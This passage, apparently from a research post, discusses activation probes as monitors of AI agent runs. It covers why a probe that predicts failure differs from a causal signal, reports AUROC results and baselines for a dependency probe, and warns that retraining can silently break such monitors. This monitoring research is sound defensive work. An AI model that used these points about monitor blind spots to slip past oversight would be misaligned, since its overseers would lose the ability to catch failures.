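A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. If a probe reliably predicts that a run will fail, an operator can stop the run whether or not the signal causes the failure. But if the operator wants to prevent the failure by changing the activations, it matters whether the model uses the signal, because changing an unused signal would remove the warning without preventing the failure.

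A monitor needs to keep working on new runs, tasks and tools. Sun and Kazakov's results on this are mixed. The AUROC of their direct-dependency probe ranged from 1.000 to 0.639 across pairs of tools. The probe read dependencies well but was not a good early predictor of failure. It scored below the positional baseline and also below a simpler probe on single calls (0.616 against 0.675), although the intervals for both differences include zero.

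*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even a method judged by its usefulness needs a suitable comparison. For a monitor, that comparison is still a baseline that uses only what is known during the run.

If the model's answers don't depend on the information a monitoring probe detects, further training could change how the model encodes that information without visibly affecting the answers. The probe would then stop working without warning, so anyone who relies on it should test it on newly labelled runs after every update to the model.
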